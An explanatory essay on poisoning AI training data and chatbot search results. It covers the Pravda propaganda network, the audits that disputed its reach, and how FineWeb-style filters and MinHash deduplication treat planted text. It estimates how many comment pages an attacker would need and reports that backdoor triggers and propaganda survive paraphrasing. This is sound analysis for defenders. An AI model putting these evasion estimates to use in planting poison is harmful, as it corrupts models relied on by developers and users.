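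He also found companies doing the same thing for profit, in areas as serious as health and personal finance. He cited a study of requests to ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, in which about 44% of cases drew on a ranking where a company had put itself first. This supports the cost argument well, since these companies had a commercial reason to influence chatbots and used a method that works through search.

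But an attacker doesn't always have to choose between the two methods. A page written for a chatbot's search tool is also on the open web, where crawlers can collect it for the next model. The attacker gets a chance to poison training data with no extra work, even if nobody would have made the effort for that chance alone.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, may be an example of a real attacker trying to poison training data. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Its term for the tactic, "LLM grooming", can cover both influencing a model's training data and influencing the pages a chatbot retrieves, and the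 two are easy to confuse.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of responses, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests that they had retrieved the articles. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the article quotes NewsGuard describing an attack on "retrieved data".

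*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes the size of the problem and its cause. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. The researchers criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

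All 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids, and argue that chatbots used Pravda because they found little else. They say that if grooming had succeeded, Pravda citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

That last step is doubtful, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes false stories spreading through fringe outlets until chatbots pick them up, and the Misinformation Review study acknowledges that some data voids may be artificial. The study has better evidence that the effect was small than that nobody intended it, though it used only 13 questions, all in English. Neither audit was designed to separate what the models had learned in training from what they found by searching.

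The closest evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation. The lab reports that the archive holds a large amount of Pravda material. It wanted to know whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had memorized any of it, but most of the articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The audit therefore shows that crawlers collected the propaganda, but not whether it got through developers' filters or changed what a model learned.

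## Does data curation remove poison before training?

Most of the text that crawlers collect never reaches a model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a sample of Common Crawl through two published sets of filters. The looser set kept 13% of the text and the stricter one kept 2.1%. Skeptics expect filters to remove most poison along with the other discarded text. Reddit users who discuss anti-AI tools disagree about whether filters remove the tools' output. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 16 threads in which users expected them to and 11 in which users claimed the output gets through.

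### The case for trusting the filters

The easiest way to plant hundreds of documents is to copy one, and deduplication reduces the copies to one or a few. Poison that trains a model to output gibberish contains gibberish, which quality filters are designed to reject. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which can remove a trigger.

The open web is only one source of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists partners' data, text generated by the company's earlier models, and examples created with experienced professionals. An outsider can't change any of these directly by publishing a page. Wikipedia, which developers also trust, is more exposed because anyone can edit it just before a snapshot.

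Attackers can't see many of the filters. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often treat curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can submit a page to its filters and see the score.

### From web page to training text

FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, shows what such filters check. After text extraction, a blocklist removes adult sites, and a language classifier drops pages that score below 0.65 for English. Simple rules then reject pages with too much repetition or an abnormal mix of words and symbols. These steps left about 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication cut that to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. Some pipelines add a learned quality filter, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the developers consider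 good.

Penedo and colleagues chose among these steps by training more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and comparing their test scores. That is a sensible way to build a better model, but it doesn't test whether a filter catches poison.

Deduplication should be the biggest obstacle for a mass poisoner, because it looks for repeated text. FineWeb finds near-copies with a method called MinHash. The software lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the software gives each one a short signature. It uses a hash function to turn each run into a random-looking number, then records the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *s*.

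FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and splits the results into 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. With *b* bands of *r* hashes each, the probability of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

The probability of a match at 75% similarity is 1 − (1 − 0.75^8)^14, or about 77%. A match is almost certain at 90% similarity, but the probability is only about 5% at 50%.

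Small differences in wording lower the similarity quickly, because each changed word breaks all five runs that contain it. A 200-word text has 196 runs. If a second version differs in ten scattered words, about 50 runs no longer match, so the two versions share 146 of 246 distinct runs. That makes them 59% similar, with about a 20% chance that MinHash pairs them. Two texts that make the same claim in independently written sentences share almost no runs, so MinHash will practically never pair them.

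But those odds are for a single pair. 250 versions of one text form 31,125 pairs, so even at 50% similarity about 1,700 pairs should match. FineWeb's software also links matches into clusters and keeps one document from each, so if A matches B and B matches C, only one of the three remains. Lightly rewording a template is therefore risky for the attacker.

Developers accept some gaps in deduplication because they only need to remove most of the repetition. Penedo and colleagues first tried deduplicating across all 96 crawls, but this removed up to 90% of the oldest ones, and in the old crawl they examined, the discarded text was better than what remained. They instead deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page that stays online can contribute one copy per crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models built from Dolma 3, describes a search that divided 12.7 billion documents into 32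 groups, compared documents only within each group, and removed 24% of documents as near-copies. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 14 bands of 8 hashes, but keeps both documents in a pair if their estimated similarity is below 80%.

### Following a planted comment

A comment on someone else's page largely avoids this kind of deduplication because the rest of each page is different. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3.

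| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filtering steps together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference. (The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%.)

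At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus must try about 186,000 randomly sampled pages. But an attacker can see which pages have comments and skip the others, which reduces the number to about 6,300 (250 divided by the remaining odds, 0.719 × 0.055). Graf and colleagues don't report that figure, but it follows from their rates.

The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not find significant. They rejected most poisoned pages because they reject most pages of any kind. Filtering like this reduces the number of poisoned documents but hardly changes their share of the remaining data. It makes it harder to plant a backdoor that needs a certain number of documents, but gives little protection against sabotage that depends on the poisoned share.

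The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, though. The researchers tested posting only on their own WordPress sites, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments, so they didn't measure the effect of moderators, spam filters or bans. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to find about 28,000 pages with comments, not 6,300.

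The planted comments were also much shorter, averaging about 50 tokens, whereas the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments averaged about 1,700. When Graf and colleagues trained models on such text, their smallest dose was 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. At the measured survival rates, getting that many into the corpus would mean posting on about 260,000 pages, so the familiar figure of 250 makes this attack look easier than it is.

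The poison in these training runs favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Without poison, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. The smallest dose raised this to 63.7%, a gain of 11.2 percentage points, which instruction tuning reduced to 2.3. At the largest dose, 0.1%, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. Removing the question-and-answer labels from the planted text made it harder to spot, but the effect on the largest model disappeared. These results favor the skeptics, although Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found that belief manipulation persisted in models several times larger.

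Advertisements proved useless for planting text. Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on Common Crawl pages, because Common Crawl doesn't run the code that loads them. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most ads loaded in separate frames, and no advertiser's words appeared in the page's own text.

Rewriting pages is a serious obstacle to the gibberish backdoor but a much smaller one to propaganda. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, and the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Propaganda claiming that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because the model was told to improve the prose, not to check the claims.

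Graf and colleagues also had another model revise planted comments over several rounds, using results from the public filters as feedback, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive. One likely reason is that the filters score the whole page, and the comment is only a small part of it. Since access to the filters helped so little, keeping them secret may not hinder attackers much, at least for comments.

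### Poison that people have deployed

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested poison from tools already in use. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked some by hand. Of the 164 code samples they checked, 66.5% had defects such as nonexistent functions or broken logic. The public pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open coding model, passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. The pipeline checks whether a file looks like normal code, and nearly all of the service's code did. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the proportion.

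Results for text depended on the pipeline. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed three public pipelines.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed nearly all the genuine documentation. Used alone, its learned quality filter kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Much of Poison Fountain's output imitates technical documentation, and the filter doesn't check whether the documentation is true.

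The study also covered tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. Output from two of them, Nepenthes and Iocaine, passed the text pipelines at most 6.7% of the time. But 69.1% of the archived pages from a blogger's homemade tarpit passed FineWeb's filters.

Some of this material has reached web archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that Reddit users had identified as running such tools, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched two 2025 crawls in FineWeb, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Such pages can therefore get into a training dataset, but one page of babble is unlikely to affect a model, and the researchers did not train any models on the material. The StarCoder2 result depends on someone uploading the defective code to public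 repositories.

### Could large models do without filters?

Mohri and colleagues question whether developers will always want so much filtering. In their main comparison, they trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, with many passes over the data. The smallest model did better with most of the filters, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. Adding random strings did large models little harm, and adding pages with their words shuffled even helped, probably because related words still appeared together.

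Skeptics can take this as evidence that feeding gibberish to crawlers is a poor way to ruin a large model. But the same result gives developers a reason to filter less, and without the filtering steps that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need only about one-eighteenth as many pages. Mohri and colleagues also accept that false text that looks just like good text could do harm. They found little of it in Common Crawl, but a capable poisoner would try to add it.

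The researchers predict that a pool of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens could beat a standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, a scale developers may not reach soon. By the usual approximation, that is ten passes over the pool with a model of roughly 70 trillion parameters.

### What the companies disclose

The same text passed C4's filters 50.8% of the time and DCLM-baseline's 0.1% of the time, so a pass rate measured on a public pipeline such as Dolma 3 can't predict the rate in the private pipelines at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It can show that quality filters don't reliably detect poison, which matters if those companies use similar filters.

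AI developers' own documents suggest that they curate their training data. OpenAI lists "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering" for public datasets and says it may use keyword rules and classifiers to remove illegal content. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it specifies is reducing personal information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering.

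None of these passages describes screening for deliberately planted text, as distinct from poor, harmful or illegal text. The companies may still screen for it. The public summaries follow an EU template whose section on data processing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, covers what people need to know to exercise their rights. A company has little reason to describe its defenses against poisoning there, and attackers could read the description.

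The summaries suggest that the open web still matters. The template requires companies to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they use for a type of content, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. OpenAI names Common Crawl. That is also the only individual dataset described in Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, according to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab. But 3% of the public data could be a small share of all the training data, so the summaries don't settle how much licensed and synthetic text have reduced the web's role.

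Developers would need to check for more than quality to screen out deliberate poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to spot newly added text. Recognizing poison from its content alone is harder. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested existing detection methods on poisoned fine-tuning data, and even the best missed most of the poison.
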